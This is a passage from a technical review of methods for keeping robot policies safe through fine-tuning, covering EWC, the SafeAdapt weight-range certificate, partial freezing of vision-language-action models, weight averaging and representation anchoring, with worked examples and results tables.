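The safety rules stayed the same throughout, yet violations rose when the task changed. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button, and again when it returned to the button later in the sequence. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic forgetting of the safety rule. Safe EWC avoided these jumps on the arm, but it also did much less of the task. The researchers describe violations rising at the start of new tasks in the training curves for CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC.

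The two jumps on the button may have different causes. Before the first switch, the arm had never practised pressing a button near a mug. In the first steps after the switch, training had not yet changed any weights, so a frozen policy would have made the same mistakes. Protecting weights cannot prevent this kind of failure to apply an old rule in a new situation.

The second jump is better evidence of forgetting because the arm had already trained on the button task for two million steps before returning to it. Engineers could test for forgetting by saving a copy of the policy at the end of the first button stage and running it when the task returns. If the copy keeps the mug upright and the current policy doesn't, training in between erased the behaviour. The forgetting score in the table doesn't measure this because it is based on reward or success, not cost.

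Simulated driving gives similar results. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a car trained with PPO had a collision rate of 5.4% when conditions never switched and 16.6% when they switched most often. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked violations by time since the last switch and found that they came in bursts, with higher risk at several points after a switch. An average over a whole training run can hide these bursts. A warehouse arm, for example, might be much more dangerous in the first hour after an update than its monthly average suggests.

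### Protecting a policy that was never safe

Coursey and colleagues conclude that preserving "safe" weights is not enough to keep a robot safe. Their results support this for CF-EWC, but the experiment is a weak test of the general idea because the protected policy was not safe to begin with.

CF-EWC trains on the original reward, which gives the robot no reason to obey the speed limit. (The algorithm listing in the paper's appendix subtracts the cost from the reward, but the text says CF-EWC doesn't, and CF-EWC's high costs are consistent with the text.) On the intact cheetah, its final reward averaged 3,460 per 1,000-step episode. The reward at each step can't exceed the speed, so the average speed was at least 3.46 m/s, above the limit of 3.21. Some runs were slower, but the typical policy exceeded the limit when the team calculated which of its weights to protect.

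Reducing the protection for weights behind violations doesn't correct those violations. It only makes the weights easier to change, and training on the new task then shifts them towards whatever earns more reward, which for the simulated cheetah is usually running faster.

EWC also preserved very little on the cheetah, whichever weights it protected most. Forgetting was 0.242 both with and without it. In the 2025 experiments, PPO+EWC lost 26% of its reward on returning to the intact cheetah and CPO lost 47%, but Coursey and colleagues did not test plain PPO that year. The later results suggest that much of the difference came from using PPO instead of CPO. If EWC hardly affects forgetting on this robot, changing how it ranks the weights is unlikely to help much.

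A better test would start with a policy trained to obey the limit, check that it does, and then fine-tune it for reward alone while EWC protects its weights. Safe EWC doesn't provide this test because it keeps penalising violations on every new task. CF-EWC would add nothing to the test, since a policy with no violations has zero cost at every step and the formula becomes ordinary EWC. A more useful weighting might emphasise steps where the policy narrowly avoided a violation.

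Two other experiments come close to this test. Josifovski and colleagues used EWC while fine-tuning a KUKA policy for reward alone. The policy ended up unsafe, but it already hit its joint limits for some targets before fine-tuning. Anisimov and colleagues started from a fully safe policy in a grid world with holes in the ice, and EWC preserved some of the safe behaviour. After fine-tuning on a new layout, the policy made no unsafe moves in 60% of episodes on the old one, compared with 10% without EWC.

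## A certified range for every weight: SafeAdapt

With EWC, a strong enough reward can still move any weight away from its old value. SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues released in April 2026, instead confines every weight to a range and proves that any policy whose weights all lie within their ranges chooses safe actions on the source task. Fine-tuning within these ranges can therefore use any data and any reward.

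In SafeAdapt, engineers first list the safe actions in every safety-critical state. A program then searches for the largest set of weight ranges it can prove safe, and the training algorithm clips each update back into those ranges. Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds, where it kept every policy safe on the source task.

### Listing the safe actions

One of the test environments, Frozen Lake, is a grid of ice with holes in it. An agent moves up, down, left or right and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Falling into a hole ends the episode. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight into a hole. For a cell with a hole on its right, the list contains up, down and left. Cells with no hole beside them need no entry, because every action there is safe.

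A program can fill in the list from a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". The engineers don't need a full model of the environment, but they must be able to label every action in every state.

The list includes states that the source policy never visits. Fine-tuning can change the agent's route, and a check of the old route would not cover the new one.

The source policy must also be safe before the second phase begins. Anisimov and colleagues trained it for reward, then on the list until it chose a safe action in every safety-critical state. If a policy fails this check, the algorithm stops without producing any ranges. This avoids the problem in Coursey and colleagues' experiment, where the policy was already breaking the speed limit when EWC began to protect its weights.

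### Interval bounds on a two-weight network

A range contains infinitely many weight values, so no program can test every policy separately. SafeAdapt uses interval bound propagation, which runs the network's calculation on ranges instead of single numbers.

The packing arm from the first section shows how this works. Its encoder multiplies the distance to the nearest person by w₁ = 2, and its head multiplies the result by w₂ = 0.5. With a person 0.2 m away, the arm moves at 0.2 m/s, and the limit is 0.25 m/s. Suppose that w₁ may be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 and w₂ anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55:

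- The encoder's signal is between 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 and 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44.
- The speed is between 0.36 × 0.45 = 0.162 and 0.44 × 0.55 = 0.242 m/s.

The highest possible speed is under the limit, so every pair of weights in these ranges is safe at this distance. The two ranges form a rectangle, which is the certified region. With more weights, this region is a box in many dimensions.

The ranges can be slightly wider before the highest speed reaches the limit. The first row of this table gives the rectangle with the largest area, and the other rows show what happens if the engineers freeze one of the weights:

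| Allowed change in w₁ | Allowed change in w₂ | Highest speed at 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.236 | ±0.059 | 0.25 m/s |
| ±0.5 | 0 (frozen head) | 0.25 m/s |
| 0 (frozen encoder) | ±0.125 | 0.25 m/s |

A frozen weight has a range of zero width. Freezing the head weight more than doubles the encoder weight's range, because the two weights share one safety margin.

Clipping prevents the earlier accident with the frozen head, in which the encoder drifted to w₁ = 5. With the ranges in the second row, a training step may still move w₁ to 5, but the program resets it to 2.5. The arm then moves at no more than 0.25 m/s when a person is 0.2 m away. Clipping also slows the arm when the person is farther away, so at 1 m it reaches 1.25 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s.

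A box also excludes some safe policies, such as the earlier pair w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0.2, which leaves the arm's behaviour unchanged but lies outside all three sets of ranges. A box sets each weight's range separately, so it can't allow one weight to grow only when the other shrinks.

SafeAdapt looks for the box with the largest volume by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths. A box with a zero width has no volume, so this search avoids freezing any weight completely where possible, but it can still make a range so narrow that the weight hardly moves.

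### Looser bounds in deeper networks

In larger networks, the calculated ranges are often much wider than the real ones. Suppose a network scores two actions, "slow" at 3h and "fast" at 2h, where h is an internal signal between 1 and 2. Slow always has the higher score. But interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both scores depend on the same h, so it gives slow a range of 3 to 6 and fast a range of 2 to 4. These ranges overlap, so the program can't certify that the arm chooses slow.

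*BARRIER* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from trained models, describes how this error grows with repeated interval steps. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, who developed the box search that SafeAdapt uses, point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) that uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search gives the early weights very narrow ranges. As an unintended result, the early layers of a deep enough network are effectively frozen.

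### The three-quarters threshold

In Frozen Lake, the policy gives each of the four actions a probability, and after training the agent always takes the most probable one. That action is either safe or unsafe, so checking its safety gives the search no gradient to follow. Anisimov and colleagues therefore use the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly with the weights.

With three safe actions and one unsafe one, a total probability above 3/4 for the safe actions proves that the agent's choice is safe. At least one safe action must then have a probability above 1/4, and the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the most probable action is safe.

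The same argument works for any number M of safe actions, with a threshold of M/(M + 1). When the total probability of the safe actions is above this threshold, at least one of them has a probability of more than 1/(M + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(M + 1).

A total below the threshold doesn't settle the question. Both of these policies give the three safe actions a total of 0.60:

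| Safe action A | Safe action B | Safe action C | Unsafe action | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | safe |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | unsafe |

Proposition 1(4) in the paper, under which every policy with a safe total at or below the threshold is unsafe, is therefore wrong as printed. Such totals are inconclusive, as the surrounding text and the appendix correctly state. With one unsafe action out of four, the policy is certainly unsafe only if the safe total is below 1/2, because the unsafe action then has more than half of the probability. The mistake doesn't affect the guarantee, which relies only on totals above the threshold.

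Scaling up a safe policy's scores can often bring it over the threshold without changing its behaviour. Suppose the best safe action has a score of 1, the unsafe action 0.9, and the other two safe actions 0. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives the safe actions a total probability of 0.66. Multiplying every score by 20 first raises the total to 0.88 and keeps the actions in the same order. Anisimov and colleagues adjust the probabilities this way before they compute the box.

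To certify a whole box, the program gives every safe action its lowest possible score and every unsafe action its highest, then requires the worst safety-critical state to pass the threshold. All states share one threshold, set by the state with the most safe actions. A state with one safe action would need only 1/2, but it has to reach 3/4 if another state has three safe actions. Sharing the threshold therefore makes the box smaller than necessary.

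### Results in two grid worlds

In the other environment, Poisoned Apple, the agent gains a point for each safe apple it collects and loses one for each poisoned apple. Anisimov and colleagues moved the holes or the apples for fine-tuning, and compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with unprotected fine-tuning, using ten random seeds.

They measured safety as the share of safety-critical states in which the policy would choose a safe action, whether or not the agent ever visits those states, and as the share of test runs without an unsafe action. The table also includes the scaling test, which used Frozen Lake layouts of three sizes with the holes arranged differently.

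| Test | Protection | Safe critical states (source) | Safe runs (source) | Source reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | none | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | none | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
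| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 | none | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 | EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 | none | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 | EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
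| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | none | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the standard Frozen Lake, all three methods solved the new task, but only SafeAdapt kept all ten policies safe on the old layout. The unprotected policies still chose correctly in 88% of the critical states, but one wrong choice on the agent's usual route is enough to end almost every run in a hole.

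EWC shows the same effect on the larger lakes. Between the smallest and largest diagonal layouts, its share of safe states rose from 67% to 79%, but its share of safe runs fell from 30% to 12%. Longer routes pass more holes. If the agent had an independent 79% chance of choosing safely at each cell, it would get past nine such cells safely only 12% of the time.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to EWC, because the paper lists only one penalty strength, λ = 5,000, for both environments. A stronger penalty might have kept more policies safe, perhaps with worse performance on the new task, but it still wouldn't have provided a proof of safety.

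Poisoned Apple is weaker evidence for SafeAdapt because all the test runs there were safe, even without protection. The unprotected and EWC policies would have made unsafe choices in about 7% of the critical states, but they didn't reach those states. SafeAdapt removed those unsafe choices, which could still matter if something later pushed the agent off its route.

SafeAdapt also did nothing to preserve skill in Poisoned Apple. The source policy had earned 1.96 on the old task, and SafeAdapt's policy earned 0.91, the same as with no protection. The scores are consistent with an agent that used to collect two apples and now collects one, with a small deduction for each step. The certificate only rules out unsafe actions, so an agent that avoids them but collects nothing would also satisfy it.

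The success rate can mislead in the other direction. Success in Poisoned Apple means collecting all the safe apples, whatever else the agent picks up. Before fine-tuning, the source policy had a success rate of 100% on the new layout but a reward of −0.04, which would happen if the agent collected a poisoned apple as well as the safe one.

### The cost of a larger grid

On the 8×8 lake, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the source task but solved the new one only 88% of the time, while the other methods always solved it. This is the only layout where its ranges seem to have limited what the agent could learn. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network and training settings for all lake sizes, so a larger network might do better, or it might have looser bounds and leave less room to change the weights.

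The 8×8 figures also don't fit the stated ten seeds. If each seed gives one pass or fail, ten seeds can produce 0.8 or 0.9 but not 0.88. The reported means and standard deviations match seven successes out of eight for SafeAdapt and one out of eight for EWC. The drop on the new task would then come from a single failed policy. The two missing seeds could change these results if, for example, the algorithm found no certified region for them.

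### Choosing which weights may move

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found in tests on handwritten digits that the largest box isn't necessarily the best one for learning the next task. The box kept growing as the search continued, but the best boxes came early. The later search mostly widened the ranges of weights that had little effect on the output, and left the weights that the next task needed almost no room to change.

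Freezing some weights before the search can improve accuracy on the new task. In one test, a network learned one pair of digits and then another. With no weights frozen in advance, its accuracy on the second pair was 20%. The team then used a few examples of the second pair to estimate which weights the network would need to learn it, and froze most of the others. Accuracy rose to 73% with 82.5% of the weights frozen, but fell to between 5% and 7% with 95% frozen. Without those examples, the best result was 39%, with 5% of the weights frozen. The results varied widely between runs, but they fit the two-weight example, in which freezing the head left more of the safety margin for the encoder.

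In tests on text classifiers built on large language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the language model fixed and computed ranges only for a final linear layer. This avoids loose bounds from the early layers. It also prevents drift in the signals entering the last layer, which was the problem with the packing arm's frozen head. But the last layer can only use the features that the frozen model already provides.

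Computing the ranges is fairly quick for a small network. In the digit tests, training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the box, including 13 seconds for the search, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

### What the proof doesn't cover

The proof depends on the list of unsafe actions. If the engineers leave a hole off the list, an agent following a certified policy may walk into it. The proof also applies only when the agent takes its most probable action. A policy that just meets the 3/4 threshold could give the unsafe action almost a quarter of the probability, so an agent that samples its actions from those probabilities could often take it. PPO, the algorithm used for fine-tuning, explores this way, so the guarantee doesn't extend to exploration.

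The new task has no protection, so the agent can fall into the new holes any number of times while it learns the new Frozen Lake layout. To protect the new task afterwards, engineers would have to list its unsafe actions, compute a second box and keep the weights inside both. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) had already introduced a range for each weight that carries over from task to task. Each new task can only narrow these ranges, and they may eventually contain no policy that solves the next task. Even for a single new task, Anisimov and colleagues prove only that the policies in the box are safe, not that any of them performs the task well.

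Frozen Lake also makes this easier because the network receives an input that identifies the task. If that input is 0 on the source task, the weights attached to it have no effect there, and the program could let them vary freely. The agent can then learn to act differently on the new layout without changing the old behaviour. Poisoned Apple has no such input, although the agent can see where the apples are.

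Within these limits, the guarantee applies to the policy itself, so the agent doesn't need a run-time filter that might hide forgetting.

### What a robot arm would need

A robot arm can't use a finite list, because distances and speeds vary continuously. The ranges computed above for a person at 0.2 m are not safe at 0.24 m, where the arm could reach 0.3 m/s. Interval arithmetic can handle this by treating the distance as a range too, for example from 0 to 0.25 m. But the original arm already moves at exactly the speed limit when a person is 0.25 m away, so neither weight could increase unless the other decreased. SafeAdapt's symmetric ranges would then shrink to zero, which would freeze the whole policy. The engineers would have to start with a slower arm so that the weights could change during learning.

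Momentum is a harder problem because SafeAdapt labels an action by what can happen in the next step. That is enough on a grid where the agent can always stop or turn. Suppose instead that an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person 0.3 m away and can slow down by 2 m/s every second. If it keeps going for another 0.1 seconds, it is still 0.2 m from the person, so the next state is not a collision. But the arm needs 0.25 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid one by braking. A useful label would have to mark "keep going" as unsafe while the arm is still 0.3 m away, and calculating that requires a model of how the arm moves.

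Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) solved a version of this problem in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, five years before SafeAdapt. They looked for a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe ones, and that the system can never leave as long as each of the policy's weights stays within a given range. A neural network proposes such a set, and a solver searches for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, the network is trained on it and the process repeats. A successful proof covers the system's behaviour for unlimited time.

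Lechner and colleagues certified boxes for three simulated tasks with continuous states and known equations of motion: stabilising a simple unstable system, balancing a pendulum and avoiding a moving intruder. They also proposed clipping weights into the box while a safe policy learns to earn more reward, but their experiments measured how large a box they could prove safe, not how well a policy learned inside it. SafeAdapt's claim to be the first certificate of its kind therefore depends on applying the idea to a change of task and not needing a full model of the environment.

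In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) divided a vehicle's possible states into cells and calculated which cells it could reach next under each group of controllers. Working backwards from the obstacles, they ruled out every cell from which a collision might be unavoidable. After training, a program adjusted the last layer's weights so that the controller belonged to a group proved safe in its cell. In a physical test, a small car drove several laps of a track without a collision. The calculation included a margin for errors in the model, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position.

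Sun and Shoukry trained their controllers from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car could keep its safety through fine-tuning. The computation time their method needs also grows quickly with the number of state variables. In a test on simple systems, going from two state variables to ten increased the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time to build the map of possible moves from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours. An arm with seven joints has fourteen variables if each joint has an angle and a speed, not counting the position of a person. At the same rate of growth, its map would take more than a month to build on the same single processor core.

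Testing a sample of states would take less computation, but the guarantee would be weaker. With the formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, getting all 1,000 sampled states right gives 95% confidence that the policy is wrong in at most 3.9% of states. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 1.5 million samples. The samples must also match the mix of situations the robot will meet, and fine-tuning changes that mix.

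No test of SafeAdapt on a physical robot seems to have appeared since April 2026. The methods that handle continuous motion rely on a few measured quantities, such as angles and distances. A vision-language-action model receives camera images instead, so engineers would first need to define precisely which images show a person within reach.

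## Freezing whole parts of a vision-language-action model

SafeAdapt sets a separate range for every weight, which is practical in a small network. A VLA can have seven billion weights, so engineers usually freeze large blocks of them, such as everything that processes camera images. Several teams have compared freezing different blocks, measuring how often the robot completed its task and how well it coped with unfamiliar objects and scenes. None of these fine-tuning experiments counted safety violations.

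### From camera image to movement

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it on recordings of people operating robots. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an openly available VLA, describes a typical design. With the action head that many newer models add, the parts are:

- The vision encoders divide the image into patches and pass on a list of numbers for each patch. OpenVLA has two of them. DINOv2 mostly captures shape, depth and position, while SigLIP mostly captures what the objects are.
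- The projector, or bridge, is a small network that converts these numbers into a form the language model accepts.
- The early layers of the language model combine the image with the written instruction, and the late layers turn the result into signals for choosing a movement.
- The action head converts those signals into movement, usually seven numbers that set the change in the gripper's position and rotation and whether it opens or closes.

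OpenVLA has no separate action head. Its language model picks one of 256 codes for each of the seven numbers.

If a VLA controlled the packing arm, the encoders would pass on where the person is, the language model would combine this with the instruction to pack, and the head would set the speed. Fine-tuning any of these parts could stop the arm from slowing down.

### Freezing one part at a time

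*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares VLAs trained with different parts frozen with fully trained ones on two simulated benchmarks. In SimplerEnv, an arm does tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, and the unfamiliar tests change the surroundings or the object. In LIBERO, the arm trains on 90 household tasks, and the unfamiliar tests come from four other sets of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

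| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, practised | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar | LIBERO, practised | LIBERO, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 8.9 | 83 | 2.5 |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 | 92 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 33.6 | 89 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.7 | 73 | 1.0 |
| Early language layers | 0.0 | 2.2 | 91 | 4.5 |
| All language layers | 0.0 | 1.2 | 29 | 1.5 |
| Entire VLM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19 | 0.3 |

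Freezing the language model cut the success rate to nearly zero on SimplerEnv and by more than half on LIBERO. These models started from a VLM that had never controlled a robot, so their language layers still had to learn to produce movements. The LIBERO model's action head reads signals from many layers of the VLM, which may be why it still learned something with the language model frozen.

Freezing the vision encoders generally helped. When instructed to put a bowl on a plate, the fully trained policy reached for a cabinet. The policy with frozen encoders grasped the bowl but didn't place it accurately.

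There were exceptions. Freezing only SigLIP lowered success on the practised LIBERO tasks from 83% to 73%. Freezing the early language layers raised it to 91% but reduced success on SimplerEnv to zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the task. It may also depend on the model, because they used MiniVLA-OFT on SimplerEnv and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO.

They also write that freezing just the early language layers improves results on unfamiliar tests by 1–3%. This matches the table only if the comparison is with freezing all the language layers. Compared with full training, freezing the early layers lowered success on the unfamiliar SimplerEnv tests from 8.9% to 2.2%. The unfamiliar LIBERO results of 2.5% and 4.5% are weak evidence either way, because each appears to come from 400 attempts, which makes them 10 and 18 successes.

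### Letting some parts move further than others

Huang and colleagues' alternative to freezing, also called MAPS, pulls each part back towards its original weights with a different strength. The vision encoders get the strongest pull and the language model gets none. With the parts numbered from k = 1 to K in the order DINOv2, SigLIP, bridge, language model, the strength is:

λₖ = λ_max × (1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

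For four parts and λ_max = 1, the strengths are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A new action head has no original weights to return to, so it trains freely.

After each training step, the program checks whether the latest gradient favours moving back towards the original weights. If it does, and the step has nevertheless taken the part further away, the program undoes some of the movement. This can happen because the optimiser also follows an average of earlier gradients. The correction is:

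corrected weights = new weights − λₖ × r × (new weights − original weights)

Here r is the increase in distance from the original weights, divided by the new distance. Suppose a part has a single weight that started at 2.0, had reached 2.4 and has just moved to 2.5. Its distance grew from 0.4 to 0.5, so r = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the correction subtracts 0.1 × λₖ. After the correction, the weight would be 2.40 if it were in DINOv2, 2.43 in SigLIP, 2.47 in the bridge and 2.50 in the language model.

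With MAPS, MiniVLA-OFT succeeded on 30.0% of practised and 35.8% of unfamiliar SimplerEnv tests. Pulling every part equally strongly towards its pretrained weights gave 26.5% and 13.6%, so varying the strength clearly helped on the unfamiliar tests. But simply freezing DINOv2 gave similar results to MAPS, at 30.5% and 33.6%. On LIBERO, MAPS reached 88% on practised and 4.75% on unfamiliar tests, about the same as freezing the early language layers.

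On each benchmark, a different plain freezing option did about as well as MAPS. The main advantage of MAPS may be that engineers don't have to find the right part to freeze. They still have to choose λ_max, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 across models and benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues also trained a real Franka arm on 600 demonstrations of four tasks, such as lifting a drink can and closing a laptop. In 40 attempts at the practised tasks, MAPS succeeded 29 times and full training 16 times. When objects or positions were changed, MAPS succeeded 21 times and full training 9 times. They didn't test the frozen versions on the real arm, so it isn't clear whether MAPS would have beaten those too.

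### Why OpenVLA did better with a trainable vision encoder

*OpenVLA* had reported the opposite result for vision encoders a year earlier. After full fine-tuning on new tasks with a real Franka arm, the model succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% when the vision encoder was frozen during fine-tuning, with 33 attempts each. The paper suggests that features learned from web images lack the fine spatial detail needed for precise control.

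In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that training the vision encoder was essential. One of their benchmarks was SimplerEnv, so the choice of benchmark can't fully explain the disagreement. They found that an encoder first trained on robot action data worked better, even when frozen, which supports the idea that web training leaves something out. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) used a similar training recipe and measured how well a model's internal features match robot trajectories. The model with a frozen encoder scored 38–49% lower than the one with a trainable encoder.

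The type of encoder may explain part of the difference. OpenVLA's freezing test used a smaller version of the model with only SigLIP, while Huang and colleagues' models also had DINOv2, which supplies more of the geometric information. This fits their finding that preserving DINOv2 helped more than preserving SigLIP, but it doesn't explain why freezing both encoders gave the best result on the practised LIBERO tasks.

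Another likely reason is that full training worked badly in Huang and colleagues' SimplerEnv test. The model succeeded only 13.5% of the time and had probably overfitted to its demonstrations, so freezing part of it could help if that limited overfitting. MiniVLA-VQ, a related model that produces actions differently, reached 44.0% on the practised tasks with nothing frozen, well above any frozen version of MiniVLA-OFT.

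The new camera setup probably mattered too. OpenVLA's developers had already trained it on many robots before adapting it to this arm, but they concluded that its visual features still had to adapt to the new scene. If a warehouse moves its cameras, freezing the encoder could therefore make the arm worse at locating both people and boxes.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Engineers can also fine-tune everything and then move the weights part of the way back. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, call this method RETAIN. It calculates each final weight as:

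θ_final = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

With α = 0 the robot keeps its old policy, and with α = 1 it gets the fully fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 2 to 5 and α is 0.5, the final weight is 3.5.

These experiments started from policies that could already control a robot, unlike the MAPS experiments. The team taught a Franka arm to wipe a whiteboard, using about 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a drying rack, using about 100. All the demonstrations for a task came from one setting. The team chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 by testing in one unfamiliar scene, then ran the final tests in two others.

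In those final tests, ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 30–50% of the time on average. RETAIN succeeded more than 60% of the time with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. It also did about as well as the original policy on 44 other real-world tasks. These tasks come closest to testing whether the policy retained its earlier behaviour, but the team scored only task success.

Yadav and colleagues then tried a separate α for each part of the model in LIBERO. Averaging only the language weights worked about as well as averaging everything, and the vision encoder and action head did best with their fully fine-tuned weights. This is nearly the reverse of MAPS, which restricts changes to the vision encoders and lets the language model change freely. The difference is probably due to the starting points. A VLM's language layers have to change a lot before they can produce any movement,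 but a trained robot policy's language layers already can, so large changes to them are more likely to damage something useful.

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, show that averaging can fail badly when the two models are too different. They averaged a VLA with the VLM it came from, hoping to restore the VLA's ability to describe scenes. The VLA alone succeeded on 70–88% of tasks in three LIBERO sets. When the average was 90% VLA (α = 0.9), success fell to 5–17%, and at α = 0.7 it was zero. They recovered most of the skill by splitting each layer's weight changes into many components and learning a separate α for each.

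Averaging weights is also different from averaging behaviour. In the packing arm's two-weight network, the pairs (2, 0.5) and (5, 0.2) produce the same speeds, but their average, (3.5, 0.35), makes the arm 22.5% faster at every distance. With a person 0.24 m away, the arm moves at 0.24 m/s under either original policy and at 0.29 m/s under the averaged one, which is above the limit of 0.25 m/s. Because two safe policies can average to an unsafe one, engineers would have to test the averaged policy for safety from scratch. They could choose α by counting violations as well as successes.

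### Anchoring the internal signals

Freezing, MAPS and RETAIN all act on the weights. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises changes in the signals that pass between layers. Its method, Anchor-Align, keeps a frozen copy of the original VLM and gives it the same images and instructions as the model in training. Training minimises both the error in the robot's movements and the mean squared difference between the two models' signals across all layers of the language model.

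For example, if a layer's signal is (1.0, 0.4) in the frozen copy and (1.2, 0.1) in the trained model, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, and the penalty is their mean, 0.065. The weights can change freely as long as the signals stay similar. The penalty would discourage the kind of drift that made the packing arm's frozen head command a dangerous speed. But the penalty only compares signals on the training images, which may never show a person nearby.

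The second half of Anchor-Align trains the model to name the direction of each movement, such as "left" or "up", from the same image. Dalal and colleagues compared the full method with several others on two harder versions of LIBERO. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions and rearranges or swaps objects, and LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting and camera position. All rows here use VLA-Adapter as the base model.

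| Method | LIBERO-PRO success | LIBERO-Plus success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Frozen VLM | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| MAPS | 64.9% | 86.3% |
| Anchoring only | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Anchoring and naming directions | 71.9% | 90.3% |

Anchoring alone did better than MAPS on both, and much better than freezing the VLM. Even the full method succeeded only 22.6% of the time when objects had swapped positions, compared with 2.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

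In a test on a real robot arm, a policy learned to pick up a green mug and was then asked for a pink one. With ordinary fine-tuning, the arm still took the green mug in 90% of attempts. With Anchor-Align, it always took the pink mug but placed it correctly only 40% of the time.

Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed 94% of the models' ability to answer questions about pictures within 10,000 steps, while Anchor-Align kept about 65% of it. A fully frozen VLM keeps all of this ability because its weights don't change, but it had the lowest success rates in the table.

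In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that a model can keep its knowledge about a scene and still not use it well to control its movements. They fine-tuned two VLAs with low-rank adaptation, one that output its movements as ordinary text and one that output them as arbitrary codes. Both kept most of their ability to answer questions about images. But when the task was to pick up the object above a picture of a cartoon character, the model that used text succeeded 60% of the time and the model that used codes 30%.

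### Completing a task unsafely

The same gap matters for safety. Researchers have looked for signals inside VLAs that indicate danger, and a frozen encoder might well preserve such a signal. But the arm also has to slow down in response, and MAPS leaves the language layers and action head that produce this response free to change.

Success rates wouldn't reveal the loss of safe behaviour. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) separates skill from safety by sorting test runs into four groups: safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. For example, a packing policy might succeed in 90 of 100 runs before fine-tuning, 85 of them safely. Afterwards it might still succeed in 90, but only 60 of them safely. Unsafe successes would have risen from 5 to 30 with no change in the success rate.

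This gap can be large. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs of existing VLAs for violations such as pressing on something with more than 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm or tilting a carried object by more than 15°. Fifteen policies succeeded on more than 90% of LIBERO tasks, yet each was unsafe in 18–28% of runs. VLA-Adapter, which Huang's and Dalal's teams both used, was the safest of the policies tested. It had a 97.6% success rate but still broke a rule in 18.0% of runs.

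More skilled models weren't reliably safer either. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA but completed fewer runs without a violation, 72.0% compared with 77.4%. These figures come from different policies, not from one policy before and after fine-tuning, so they don't measure forgetting.

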